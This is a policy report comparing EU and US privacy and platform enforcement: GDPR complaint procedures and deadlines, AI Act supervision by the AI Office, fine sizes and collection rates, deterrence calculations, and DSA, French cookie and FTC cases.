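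Authorities currently apply different national tests for accepting a complaint. Under the new rules, a person has to give a name and contact details, information that helps identify the company, and a description of the alleged violation. National rules on matters such as language and signatures still apply, but an authority can't require more information before accepting a complaint. The lead authority has to accept the receiving authority's view that a complaint is admissible.

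| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Reject an incomplete complaint | 2 weeks |
| Pass a complaint to the likely lead authority | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority confirms that it is responsible | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of key issues | 3 months after confirming |
| Draft decision, ordinary case | 15 months after confirming, plus up to 12 |
| Draft decision, simple case | 12 months after confirming |
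| Revised draft, or referral to the Board, after objections | 3 months |
| Final decision if nobody objects | 1 month |

The summary of key issues may be the most useful change. It sets out the main facts, the provisions the company may have broken and, where possible, the likely corrective measures. The other authorities have four weeks to comment on it, long before the lead authority drafts a decision. If the authorities still disagree about the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent decision. Authorities that have agreed on the scope normally can't object to it later. Under these rules, the dispute over sensitive data at Meta could have come up within months instead of after four years.

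Authorities must also share documents, including a company's answers to requests for information, within a week of their becoming available. An authority that knows the technology could then spot a doubtful answer while there is still time to check it.

Early resolution lets an authority close a complaint about an individual right, such as access or deletion, once it has evidence that the company has fixed the problem. The complainant has four weeks to object. The lead authority can still investigate the same practice but, as with Irish settlements, it doesn't have to.

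Companies gain clearer rights to be heard. Before the draft decision, the lead authority must send the company its preliminary findings with all the facts, evidence and legal arguments, and give it access to the file. The company then has three to six weeks to reply. If a revised draft or a Board decision relies on new points, the company can comment on those too. Complainants can comment on findings that concern their complaint and on any planned rejection of it, but they can't see trade secrets.

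### Delays the new rules leave in place

For a complaint that ends in a dispute before the Board, the limits allow about 26 months to reach a final decision, or 38 with the full extension, assuming a single round of objections. TikTok's case took 43 months without a dispute, so the limits would be a real improvement if authorities kept to them.

An authority that misses a deadline faces only limited consequences, and its late decision remains valid. If the lead authority overruns an extended deadline, another authority that has already warned of an urgent need can take temporary measures in its own country. A court can also take the delay into account if a complainant sues. These powers put useful pressure on the lead authority but don't give it more investigators.

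The 15-month deadline for the draft decision is also unclear in cases that an authority opens on its own initiative. The period starts when the lead authority confirms its responsibility after receiving a complaint. The rules on investigations also cover own-initiative cases, but they don't clearly set a starting point when there is no complaint. The Board could settle this in guidance. Until it does, the deadline is least certain for the investigations best suited to finding hidden practices. These investigations also lack the urgent procedure for settling disputes over scope.

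New facts will remain a problem because a draft decision can rely only on facts and allegations that the company has had a chance to answer. This is fair to companies, but when a company corrects its account late, as TikTok did about its Chinese servers, the authority must still hear from the company again or open another case.

The regulation does little to reduce court delays, which were the longest in the Meta case. Its preamble states that companies should preferably challenge procedural steps only together with the final decision, but this leaves national procedure largely unchanged. The right to comment at several stages could also give companies more grounds for appeal.

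EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, is more pessimistic and warns in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) that the final text could entrench old problems and create new ones. The regulation will require the Board to publish the average duration of cross-border cases, which should at least make it easier to tell who is right.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act has no lead authorities. The Commission handles general-purpose models regardless of whether or where the developer has an EU office. For most AI systems, each national market surveillance authority can act against a product on its own market.

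Under the AI Act, an authority in Spain that suspects a company based in Ireland can start the case itself, whereas under the GDPR it normally waits for Ireland's Data Protection Commission. If a national authority finds that the problem extends beyond its borders, it tells the European Commission and the other member states. When it restricts a product, they have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the restriction counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If anyone objects, the European Commission decides whether the restriction is justified.

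This removes the bottleneck of a single lead authority, but it risks 27 different interpretations. Cian O'Brien, a deputy commissioner at the DPC, has said that guidance, cooperation between regulators and rulings from the Court of Justice will be key to avoiding that (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI Act alignment will require lessons learned from GDPR, Irish regulator says*). The DPC's own experience suggests that the rulings will come later than the guidance and cooperation.

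The July 2026 amendments shifted some supervision from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. The original Act already gave the AI Office powers over a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The amendments extended those powers to systems and models developed by different companies in the same group, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions.

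The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. If a small Spanish company builds a recruitment tool on the same model, Spain's authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the tool rejects women unfairly, either company's work could be the cause, and the two regulators will need each other's evidence. National authorities can ask the AI Office for help when they can't get information about a model, but they depend on its willingness and capacity to respond.

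The GDPR and the AI Act now overlap, as in the case of Grok, the chatbot built into X. The DPC leads the investigation into whether X misused personal data to make sexualised images, and it must submit its draft decision to the other data protection authorities. The AI Office would handle a breach of the AI Act's new ban on systems that produce such images, and it can decide alone.

### For and against central enforcement

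A central enforcer saves the time that authorities spend persuading one another. In the DPC's three cases, the stage between the draft and the final decision took about 5% to 30% of the investigation. Central enforcement would remove much of that stage, but the Commission must still gather evidence and hear the company, which took most of the time in these cases. An understaffed AI Office could easily be slower than a well-run national authority.

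Central decisions may save more time in court. A company challenges the Commission directly before the EU courts, so a national court doesn't first have to hear the case and refer questions to the Court of Justice. That extra step took four years in Schrems's case. But the EU courts can be slow too, and companies have been waiting since 2022 for a ruling on the Board's decisions.

The technical argument for central enforcement is stronger. Few national authorities could assemble a team able to test a frontier model, and under national enforcement a developer would have to explain the same system to each authority. The safety unit has about three dozen staff in one place, so an engineer who learns how one developer records its tests can use that knowledge when examining the next developer.

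The Commission, however, is a political body. The GDPR guarantees the independence of data protection authorities, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and wants AI companies to invest in Europe. A commissioner might hesitate to fine an American developer during a trade dispute. There is no public evidence that this has stopped an AI case, but the Office has had its powers for only four months.

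National regulators face political pressure too. Ireland depends for jobs and tax revenue on the technology companies that the DPC supervises, and critics have long suspected that this makes the authority cautious. Moving enforcement to Brussels reduces the host country's influence but increases the influence of EU trade and industrial policy. Which influence does more harm probably depends on the year and the company.

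No other regulator can correct the AI Office if it is too lenient. When Ireland's Data Protection Commission proposed no fine for Meta under the GDPR, four other authorities had the power to force a review. National authorities have no equivalent power over decisions about general-purpose AI models. The Scientific Panel can alert the Office to a risk, and member states can complain in meetings, but neither can overrule a decision to close a case or impose a small penalty. The Court of Justice can increase a fine, but only if somebody brings a case, and a company that received a small fine has no reason to do so.

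For the most capable models, central enforcement is still the better choice. There are only a handful of developers, the necessary skills are scarce, and a model can be replaced before a ten-month dispute is settled. But the EU could keep some of the benefit of the one-stop-shop without its delays. For example, if four national authorities asked the AI Office to investigate a developer, the EU could require the Office to open a case or publish its reasons for refusing within two months. This wouldn't give the national authorities a veto, but it would make it harder for the Office to quietly ignore a problem.

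## The size of fines, how much is collected and whether conduct changes

Almost all of the largest GDPR fines came from cross-border cases, and nine of the ten largest were against big technology companies. By January 2026, authorities in the European Economic Area and the UK had imposed about €7.1 billion in fines since the law took effect, according to DLA Piper, including about €1.2 billion in the latest survey year. The Irish DPC had imposed €4.04 billion, or 57% of the total.

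GDPR fines total €7.1 billion, but most are fairly small, and companies have not yet paid most of the largest ones.

### A few very large fines

The law firm CMS keeps a public list of GDPR fines. Its *Numbers and Figures* (2026) counts 2,685 fines with a known amount and date up to 1 March 2026, totalling €6.11 billion. The mean fine is about €2.28 million, but the ten largest add up to €4.21 billion, or 69% of the total. Without those ten, the mean falls to about €710,000.

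CMS publishes only the mean fine. The median, the middle value when fines are ranked by size, would better describe an ordinary case. The two can differ widely, as they do in Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) listed 35 fines on its *Fines* page in April 2026, with a mean of €115.4 million and a median of €125,000. Typical recipients were councils, universities and the child and family agency Tusla, which the DPC fined three times in 2020.

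Only 12 of the Irish fines exceed €1 million, but they make up 99.9% of the total amount fined. Nine were against Meta's companies, two against TikTok and one against LinkedIn. Meta's share of the total is 71%.

Ordinary fines can be much smaller than Ireland's median. Spain has published 1,048 fines, or 39% of those on CMS's list, and its average fine is far below most other countries'. Luxembourg's authority imposed six fines in 2025, ranging from €1,277 to €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026).

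The mean fine is therefore a poor guide for almost any company, because a small business would usually face a much smaller fine and a large platform a far larger one. The biggest AI developers are much more like the large platforms, so the evidence on how they might respond to fines comes from about a dozen cases, most of which are still in court.

Authorities have fined very few organisations for failing to cooperate with a regulator, according to CMS. The most common reason for a fine is having no valid legal basis for using personal data. If companies often give regulators wrong answers, as TikTok did about its servers, the record of fines doesn't show it.

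### Why the published totals differ

DLA Piper's total is about €1 billion higher than CMS's, although its count ends several weeks earlier. Most of the difference is a €746 million fine against Amazon, which a Luxembourg court annulled in March 2026, after DLA Piper published its survey.

CMS appears to have removed Amazon's fine from its total. The total rose by only €487.6 million in a year, although the TikTok fine alone added €530 million, so CMS must have taken out something large. Adding Amazon's fine back gives about €1.23 billion in new fines, close to DLA Piper's figure for the year.

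The remaining gap of about €240 million probably reflects different ways of counting. DLA Piper's €1.1 billion for France includes some fines under separate rules on cookies and electronic communications, because the published figures don't always separate these from GDPR fines. Some authorities disclose totals but not individual fines. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) explains that in some countries publishing a decision counts as a punishment in itself, so authorities there can't automatically publish every decision.

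Sources differ much more on the number of fines than on their total value. The EDPB counted 2,161 fines for 2025, worth €1.145 billion, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*. CMS added only 440 fines to its list in the year to March 2026. The CMS list therefore seems to include about a fifth of the fines but nearly all of the money, so the missing fines are mostly small. The median published fine is probably larger than a typical fine.

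### How much companies have paid

Ireland publishes the payment status of each fine.

| Irish fines, April 2026 | Imposed | Amount | Collected | Amount collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's companies | 9 | €2,849.5 million | 1 | €17 million |
| TikTok and LinkedIn | 3 | €1,185 million | 0 | €0 |
| All others | 23 | €3.8 million | 20 | €3.1 million |
| Total | 35 | €4,038.3 million | 21 | €20.1 million |

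The DPC has collected 60% of its fines by number but only 0.5% by value. It had received €19.9 million by the end of October 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines levied* (2024), and collected roughly €200,000 more over the next year and a half.

The difference in collection between small and large fines comes mainly from appeals, which suspend payment. If an organisation doesn't appeal, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asks the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, and the organisation then has 28 days to pay. Meta has far more to gain from contesting a €1.2 billion fine than a county council has from spending years in court over €50,000.

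The DPC doesn't regard any of its fines as uncollectable, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). It said in January that many of them depended on WhatsApp's case at the Court of Justice. A month later, the court decided only that WhatsApp could challenge the EDPB, so companies whose appeals depend on the substance of that dispute can expect to wait longer.

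Some figures in that article make collection look even worse than it is. The newspaper compared the money received each year with the fines imposed that year, and concluded that organisations had paid less than 10% of the fines from 2020. But the DPC's list shows all six of those fines as collected. The yearly figures probably count payments in the year they arrived, rather than the year the fine was imposed.

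Courts also reduce and annul fines. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut a €32 million fine on Amazon's French logistics company to €15 million. DLA Piper notes that companies have successfully appealed fines in most of the countries it surveys, so the headline totals include money that companies will not have to pay.

### Amazon's €746 million fine

Luxembourg's €746 million fine against Amazon is the largest GDPR fine to be overturned so far. The country's data protection authority, the CNPD, imposed it in 2021 because Amazon had used people's data to personalise advertising without a valid legal basis. The CNPD also ordered Amazon to change its practices, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day it failed to do so. PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746M GDPR fine* (2026) gives the full history.

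| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | La Quadrature du Net complains to the French authority |
| April 2019 | The CNPD, Amazon's lead authority, opens its investigation |
| July 2021 | The CNPD imposes the fine and the order |
| December 2021 | A court suspends the order during Amazon's appeal |
| March 2025 | The Administrative Tribunal upholds the CNPD's decision |
| March 2026 | The Administrative Court annuls the fine and sends the case back |

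The Administrative Court agreed that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon had relied on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if it needs to and its interest outweighs people's rights. The court held that Amazon did not meet this test. It also upheld findings that Amazon had informed people poorly and had not properly respected their rights to see, correct and delete their data.

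The court annulled the fine because the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon was at fault. The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that authorities can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent violation. A company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realised this. The CNPD had accepted that Amazon did not break the law on purpose, but considered this only when setting the size of the fine.

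The CNPD made its decision more than two years before that ruling. The Luxembourg court applied the ruling anyway, because the Court of Justice had explained what the GDPR had always meant. The Luxembourg court would not assess negligence itself, since that would have deprived Amazon of a first hearing on the question.

The CNPD had also treated a fine as the normal result of a violation, without considering whether another measure would be enough. Its final decision added a finding that Amazon had violated people's right to object, a charge Amazon had never had a chance to answer.

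The CNPD can still fine Amazon if it finds that Amazon was negligent and concludes that a fine is proportionate. The test for negligence isn't especially demanding. But Amazon now complies, so the CNPD would have to justify a fine purely as punishment for past conduct. It has not announced when it will decide.

In its statement on the ruling, the CNPD (2026) emphasises that its action brought Amazon into compliance. The CNPD had just lost a €746 million fine and had an obvious reason to present the case this way, but the court also found that Amazon had complied with the order before the hearing. Amazon now asks for consent before using people's data for this kind of advertising. The daily penalty probably didn't persuade Amazon to comply, because a court had suspended the order in 2021. The risk of losing the appeal may have mattered more.

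The same problem could arise under the AI Act, since the Commission must show that a model provider acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. That should be fairly easy if a developer promised a safety test and never ran it, but it would be harder if the developer misjudged whether it had crossed a disputed threshold, such as one for how much AI had accelerated its research. The AI Office will therefore need records of what the developer's staff knew at the time, as well as proof of what the developer did.

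### When a breach pays

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) applies this reasoning to data protection, comparing the profit from a violation with the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving one. Delay also matters, because the company can invest the money until it has to pay. A breach doesn't pay if

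*p* × *F* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T* > *G*,

where *p* is the detection probability, *F* the fine, *T* the number of years until the company pays, *r* the annual return it earns on the money meanwhile, and *G* its gain from the breach.

An AI developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion under the AI Act's 3% ceiling for model providers. If the company earns 8% a year on its money and pays the maximum fine five years after the breach, that is equivalent to paying about €1.02 billion at the time of the breach. The table shows how likely detection must be to make a breach unprofitable.

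| Gain from the breach | Maximum fine, paid at once | Maximum fine, paid after five years | A third of the maximum, paid after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 million | 1% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| €50 million | 3.3% | 4.9% | 15% |
| €150 million | 10% | 15% | 44% |
| €500 million | 33% | 49% | Not possible |
| €1 billion | 67% | 98% | Not possible |

"Not possible" means that the breach would pay even if the regulator were certain to detect it.

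A five-year wait for payment is not unusually long. WhatsApp still hadn't paid its 2021 fine in 2026, and Amazon has paid nothing almost eight years after the complaint against it. A law charging interest during appeals would remove some or all of the benefit of waiting. The required probabilities in the table also depend on every fine surviving in court. If judges annulled half of the fines, those probabilities would double.

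An AI developer may gain from a breach by releasing a model earlier. Suppose that skipping a promised round of safety tests lets the company launch a month sooner and earn an extra €150 million. If it would have to pay the maximum fine after five years, a 15% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. If the fine were a third of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to be 44%.

It is uncertain whether the AI Office could reach these levels. If its safety unit completed 2.7 investigations a year among ten companies, as roughly estimated earlier, each company would have a 27% chance of a completed investigation in a given year. If investigators found a particular hidden breach half the time, the chance of detecting it would be about 13.5% a year. Over the five years in which the Office can still act, that chance could reach about 50%, but only if every investigation covered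 the company's old releases as thoroughly as its new ones, which few probably would.

Published penalty rates don't measure how likely a violation is to be detected. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) compares laws by penalties per 10,000 organisations. But its GDPR rate leaves out non-EU organisations that the law also covers, which makes penalties look more common than they are. The rate also doesn't show how many organisations had broken the law.

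A fast order to stop makes a breach less attractive by reducing the gain. Suppose a breach would earn €100 million a year for six years if nobody intervened, and the maximum fine is again worth €1.02 billion after allowing for the delay. Without an order, the regulator needs about a 59% chance of detecting the breach to deter the company. If a company that is caught must also stop after two years, it loses €400 million in later gains on top of the fine, and the required chance falls to about 42%.

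Many companies don't calculate whether a breach is worth the risk of a fine. *The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality* (Potter, Corren and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 201 sources on people's rights under the GDPR and similar laws. It cites a survey in which over 80% of practitioners believed their organisations were mostly or fully compliant, though some were less confident when asked about specific duties. A company that wrongly believes it complies won't make that calculation, so guidance or a warning letter may work better on it than a larger maximum fine.

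The same review found that fear of fines was one reason companies complied, but that some smaller businesses thought they were too small to attract a regulator's attention. Raising the maximum fine does little to deter a company that considers its chance of detection close to zero, so the authority has to convince the company that it might be investigated.

### What the law changed, and what enforcement added

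Companies changed many visible practices around the time the GDPR took effect, before authorities had imposed any large fines. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study by Degeling and colleagues of 6,579 popular websites. The share with a privacy policy rose to 84.5%, and the share with a consent notice reached 62.1%. The increase in privacy policies stopped abruptly once the law applied. Eight months later, the French authority fined Google €50 million, one of the first large fines.

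These websites may have been responding to the law itself, the threat of fines or advice from their lawyers. They mostly added documents and notices. Li and colleagues cite later research showing that many consent notices pushed people towards agreeing.

Direct evidence on fines is scarce. Li and colleagues reviewed empirical studies of EU data protection law published between 1995 and March 2022 and found "little or no empirical efforts" to assess the GDPR against its stated objectives. The research on fines mostly covered which violations led to them, how amounts differed between countries, and whether software could predict them. It did not establish whether companies behaved differently afterwards.

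One reason is that researchers need a comparison group. A reliable study has to estimate what would have happened without the GDPR, as the French data protection authority explained in a paper on the law's economic effects (CNIL (2025)). But the GDPR took effect throughout the EU on the same day, and a comparison with foreign companies may understate its effect because some websites also reduced their use of cookies for American visitors. Studies of a single large fine have a similar difficulty, because other companies hear about the fine and may also change their conduct.

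Germany's states have separate data protection authorities that enforce the same law with different budgets, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of enforcement. *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2026) used these differences to test whether a regulator's resources affect how well German companies' privacy policies comply with the GDPR. The law requires companies to explain their data use in clear language, but on average their policies became harder to read after it took effect. The study found that companies complied better with this requirement where the authority had more money, and in industries that had previously received more scrutiny.

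*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, uses a simple model of inspections and a large sample of German privacy policies to compare duties that are easy to check with those that are hard. A regulator can objectively check whether a policy discloses the required facts, but has to use judgement to decide whether it is readable. Companies disclosed more after the GDPR, but their policies did not become more readable.

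This is probably the best available evidence that enforcement capacity matters separately from the law, but states with well-funded authorities may also have richer companies or better lawyers. The studies also don't show whether companies handled data differently, because readability is a feature of a document. Still, if companies neglect a duty because inspectors find compliance hard to judge, even when anyone can read the text, they may be even more tempted to neglect a duty that inspectors can't observe at all.

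Data on website visits is weaker evidence about enforcement. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, compared visits covered by the GDPR with visits that were not, across 6,387 websites in 13 countries. They estimated that the law reduced weekly visits to the average website by 4.9% within three months and 10% after 18 months. The losses kept growing during the first wave of enforcement.

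Many other things happened in that period, so enforcement may not explain the growing losses. Visit counts also measure users' behaviour rather than companies' compliance with the law. A website could lose visitors because it obtained consent properly, or because news of a fine made people more wary of it.

Comparing how companies respond to researchers and to regulators gives a rough idea of what a regulator's authority adds. In an experiment that Potter and colleagues cite, researchers emailed 448 app developers about data protection faults in their apps, and 334 (75%) ignored the message. In the ICO's cookie sweep, 96% of the sites that initially failed later passed, mostly after receiving a letter. The two groups aren't closely comparable, because a developer may have fixed a fault without replying, and the companies that supply cookie banners corrected some of the websites. Even so,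 the difference is large, and only the regulator's letters carried a threat.

A private company can also enforce rules strictly if it controls access to a market. Kollnig (2023) argues that Apple's recent privacy measures changed apps' data practices more than the GDPR did in some respects. Apple decides which apps to accept in its store, and its operating system can block some kinds of tracking, so it doesn't always have to find and punish violations afterwards.

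Repeated fines sometimes appear to have little effect. According to CMS, one Spanish telecommunications provider has received more than 80 fines from Spain's authority and more than 100 across all authorities. A company with millions of customers can make many unrelated mistakes, so the fines don't necessarily show that it kept repeating the same violation. But they suggest it could treat ordinary fines as a cost of doing business.

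### Orders compared with fines

No study appears to have compared companies that received only a fine with similar companies that received only an order. Authorities often impose both at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. The best evidence comes from cases in which the fine and the order had different outcomes.

Amazon changed its advertising practices although it never paid its fine. Within a month, OpenAI made most of the changes Italy required, long before it received the fine that a court later annulled. These cases show that a company may change its conduct without paying a fine, but they don't prove that orders work without the threat of a fine, because both companies could still have feared one.

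The French authority fined the telecoms company Orange €50 million in November 2024 and ordered it to stop reading cookies after a visitor had withdrawn consent. It closed the order in September 2025, after Orange showed that its website had stopped doing this, according to Sourcepoint's *Meta CIPA verdict upheld as French cookie enforcement distinguishes first vs third*. The order gave the authority a specific condition to check, whereas a fine alone would not have required Orange to prove that it had stopped.

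Orders can fail too, because they work only if they hold up in court and the authority can make the company obey. Clearview ignored France's order, and the Irish High Court told the DPC to reconsider its ban on TikTok's transfers to China.

How easily an authority can check compliance also depends on the type of order. Anyone with a browser can retest Orange's cookies, but an authority can't check from outside whether a company has obeyed an order to delete data. If an AI regulator ordered a developer to withdraw a model, it could soon see whether customers still had access, but it would need to inspect the company's systems to know whether staff were still using it.

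## Enforcement designs compared

How well an order or a fine works depends partly on how the authority found and proved the breach. Authorities can organise that work through complaints, sweeps, urgent orders or the one-stop-shop. Four other designs come from outside ordinary GDPR procedure: central enforcement of the EU's platform law, French action on cookies, long-running US orders against single companies, and lawsuits for compensation. The same four tests apply to all eight: whether the design found gaps that companies had not reported, how long a binding measure took, whether the company then changed its behaviour, and whether the decision survived in court.

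### Central enforcement under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The Commission itself supervises those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks of their services every year, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission department that enforces the DSA also houses the AI Office, so the DSA's enforcement record is probably the best preview of how the Office will work.

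The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and imposed the first DSA fine, €120 million, on 5 December 2025. It did not publish the decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives did, according to Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026). The 183-page decision covers three breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data.

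The advertising archive is the clearest example of how officials can test a company's claims. The DSA requires large platforms to keep every advertisement in a searchable public archive until a year after they last showed it. X maintained that its archive was complete. A researcher in Paris had a collection of 31,362 advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France, and searched the archive for a random sample of 250 of them. Only 58% were there, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). In a second sample of 11,045 advertisements from large advertisers, 52% were there.

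Officials also tested X's archive themselves. Fabbri reports that the search tool made every user wait three minutes and 20 seconds for a report, even an empty one. X said it had fixed a fault in the automated access in July 2024, but the access still didn't work when the European Commission tried it again in February 2025.

Fabbri argues that outside researchers could in principle have reproduced most of the Commission's findings against X, because those rested on publicly observable evidence. He adds that a harder question, such as whether TikTok's feed is addictive, may need investigative tools that the Commission did not use in this case. The case therefore shows that a central regulator can catch a false claim about a public feature, but it is weaker evidence that one can uncover hidden practices.

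X has been slow to change. The European Commission gave it six months from July 2026 to repair the archive and open its data to researchers, followed by an independent audit (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). That deadline falls in January 2027, 37 months after the case opened. The board of national regulators that advises on DSA cases had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to have the changes audited. X offered separate changes to its checkmarks in March, according to AFP's *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026).

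The courts have not yet upheld the decision. X, its parent company and Elon Musk filed three appeals in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. X's outside advisers could read the full file only in a room at the Commission, over five days, and X argues that these restrictions undermined its defence. Brandstätter and Hirst (2026), in *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules*, expect EU judges to examine this argument. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's appeal, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. An AI developer that challenges a Commission fine could expect similar help.

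The second fine is closer to what AI rules need, because the Commission compared a company's risk report with its product. Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, had to assess the risk that people would buy illegal goods from it. The Commission hired a testing organisation to shop there anonymously. A "very high percentage" of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive chemicals or parts that a child could choke on, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu had relied on general information about online retail in its assessment and seriously underestimated the danger.

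The Commission had to show that Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal goods, but did not have to prove what share of its goods was illegal. A modest number of purchases helped to show the poor assessment. The announcement gives no sample size or failure rate, so outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence was.

The fine came 19 months after the case opened, and the Commission backed Temu's improvement plan in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). Three weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* described Temu's product checks, moderation and penalties for sellers as ineffective. The Commission has ruled on Temu's risk assessment, but after 25 months it has made no final decision on whether Temu does enough about the risk.

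The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had identified scam advertisements as a risk in its annual reports, but that the risk stayed largely unchanged through the first four of them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). These findings came more than two and a half years after the proceedings began, and Meta can still reply to them. If the findings are right, a company can report the same risk every year without dealing with it.

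Some DSA cases end in binding commitments instead of a fine. The Law Society of Ireland's *X's €120 million fine a first under DSA* (2025) reports that on the day the Commission fined X, it announced that TikTok had agreed to improve its advertising archive. In November 2026 Meta agreed to binding commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. It has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. Commitments avoid an appeal, but they produce no ruling to guide later cases.

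### French cookie fines

The French data protection authority usually has to leave the big technology companies to their lead authorities, but cookies are an exception. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, covers storing information on people's devices. It has no one-stop-shop, so any national authority can act on what happens to users in its own country.

In September 2025 the French authority fined Google €325 million and Shein, an online fashion retailer, €150 million. Google had placed ads among people's emails in Gmail without their consent. It also hadn't clearly told people opening an account that they had to accept advertising cookies to use its services. Shein's website stored advertising cookies as soon as a visitor arrived and stored new ones after the visitor clicked "refuse all". Officials could use a browser to establish this last fault, a clear gap between documented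 and actual practice.

Even so, neither case was quick. The Google fine came three years after a complaint from noyb, and the Shein fine came about two years after officials inspected the site. These delays occurred even though the authority didn't have to consult regulators abroad and the facts were easy to see, so removing the one-stop-shop doesn't guarantee a fast decision.

This design's effect on conduct is easier to see than that of most others. Shein corrected its website before the authority decided the case. After an earlier cookie fine, announced in January 2022, Google added a "reject all" button for users across Europe, not only in France. But the 2025 fine was Google's third over cookies in five years, each for a somewhat different practice. Google seems to fix the specific practices the authority identifies but take less care over those it hasn't yet addressed.

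These decisions also have a good record on appeal. In 2022 France's highest administrative court upheld cookie fines of €100 million on Google and €35 million on Amazon, and confirmed that the French authority could act alone. No ruling on the 2025 fines appears to be public. The exception may not last, because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to move much of the law on cookies into the GDPR, where the one-stop-shop would probably apply.

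### Federal Trade Commission orders

When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accuses a company of deceiving its customers, the company usually settles by accepting an order that typically lasts 20 years. The order contains rules written for that company. The first settlement often carries no fine, but breaking the rules brings financial penalties.

Facebook accepted such an order in 2012. The FTC had accused the company of telling people they could keep information private and then sharing it. The order banned misleading statements about privacy and required a full privacy programme, which an outside assessor had to examine every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do this.

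Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice warning people that apps their friends used could collect their data, according to the FTC's 2019 complaint. The apps went on collecting it. One of them gathered data on up to 87 million people, and its developer passed the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The Guardian reported the transfer in December 2015. In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance". The FTC started investigating in March 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee went to the press.

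PwC missed the problem largely because it tested the controls that Facebook had described. For outside apps, the main control was requiring developers to accept Facebook's terms. The FTC alleged that Facebook did not vet developers before giving them data, and that it treated rule-breakers more leniently if they were worth money to it. An assessor who checks that every developer has accepted the terms will find that the control works as designed, even though it does not protect users.

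The order did make punishment faster and heavier once someone else had exposed the breach. In July 2019, about 16 months after the investigation started, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The penalty was roughly 9% of its 2018 revenue, more than twice the GDPR's upper limit. Facebook paid it in 2020 after a judge approved the settlement. Google's case moved faster. In February 2012, a Stanford researcher showed that Google was bypassing the cookie settings in Apple's browser, contrary to what it had told users. Google was already under an FTC order, and by August it had agreed to pay $22.5 million.

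Under Facebook's new order, the assessor must gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may no longer rely mainly on what management says. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance and could face criminal penalties for a false statement. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The previous assessor had largely failed to find faults. The testing requirement may explain the difference, but only one company was assessed under each version, so other explanations are possible. Meta disputes the FTC's conclusions, and two of the five commissioners objected in 2019 that the settlement left Facebook's business model intact.

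### Claims for compensation

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can sue a company for damage, including distress, caused by a violation. Picart-Cartron (2026), in *AI and Personal Data Regulation*, considers the regulators' use of sanctions unsatisfactory and argues that such claims can also prevent violations. He suggests that people may turn to the courts if they lose trust in the authorities.

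The Court of Justice has gradually made compensation claims under the GDPR easier to bring, without making them lucrative. In May 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, it ruled that claimants must have suffered damage from a violation, but that the damage need not be serious. That December, in a case over a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, it accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage and put the burden of proving adequate security on the organisation. In September 2025, in a case about a German bank that had sent details of a job applicant's salary talks to the wrong person, it confirmed that feelings such as worry or annoyance can qualify if the claimant proves them. The court has also held that compensation must make up for the harm and not punish the company.

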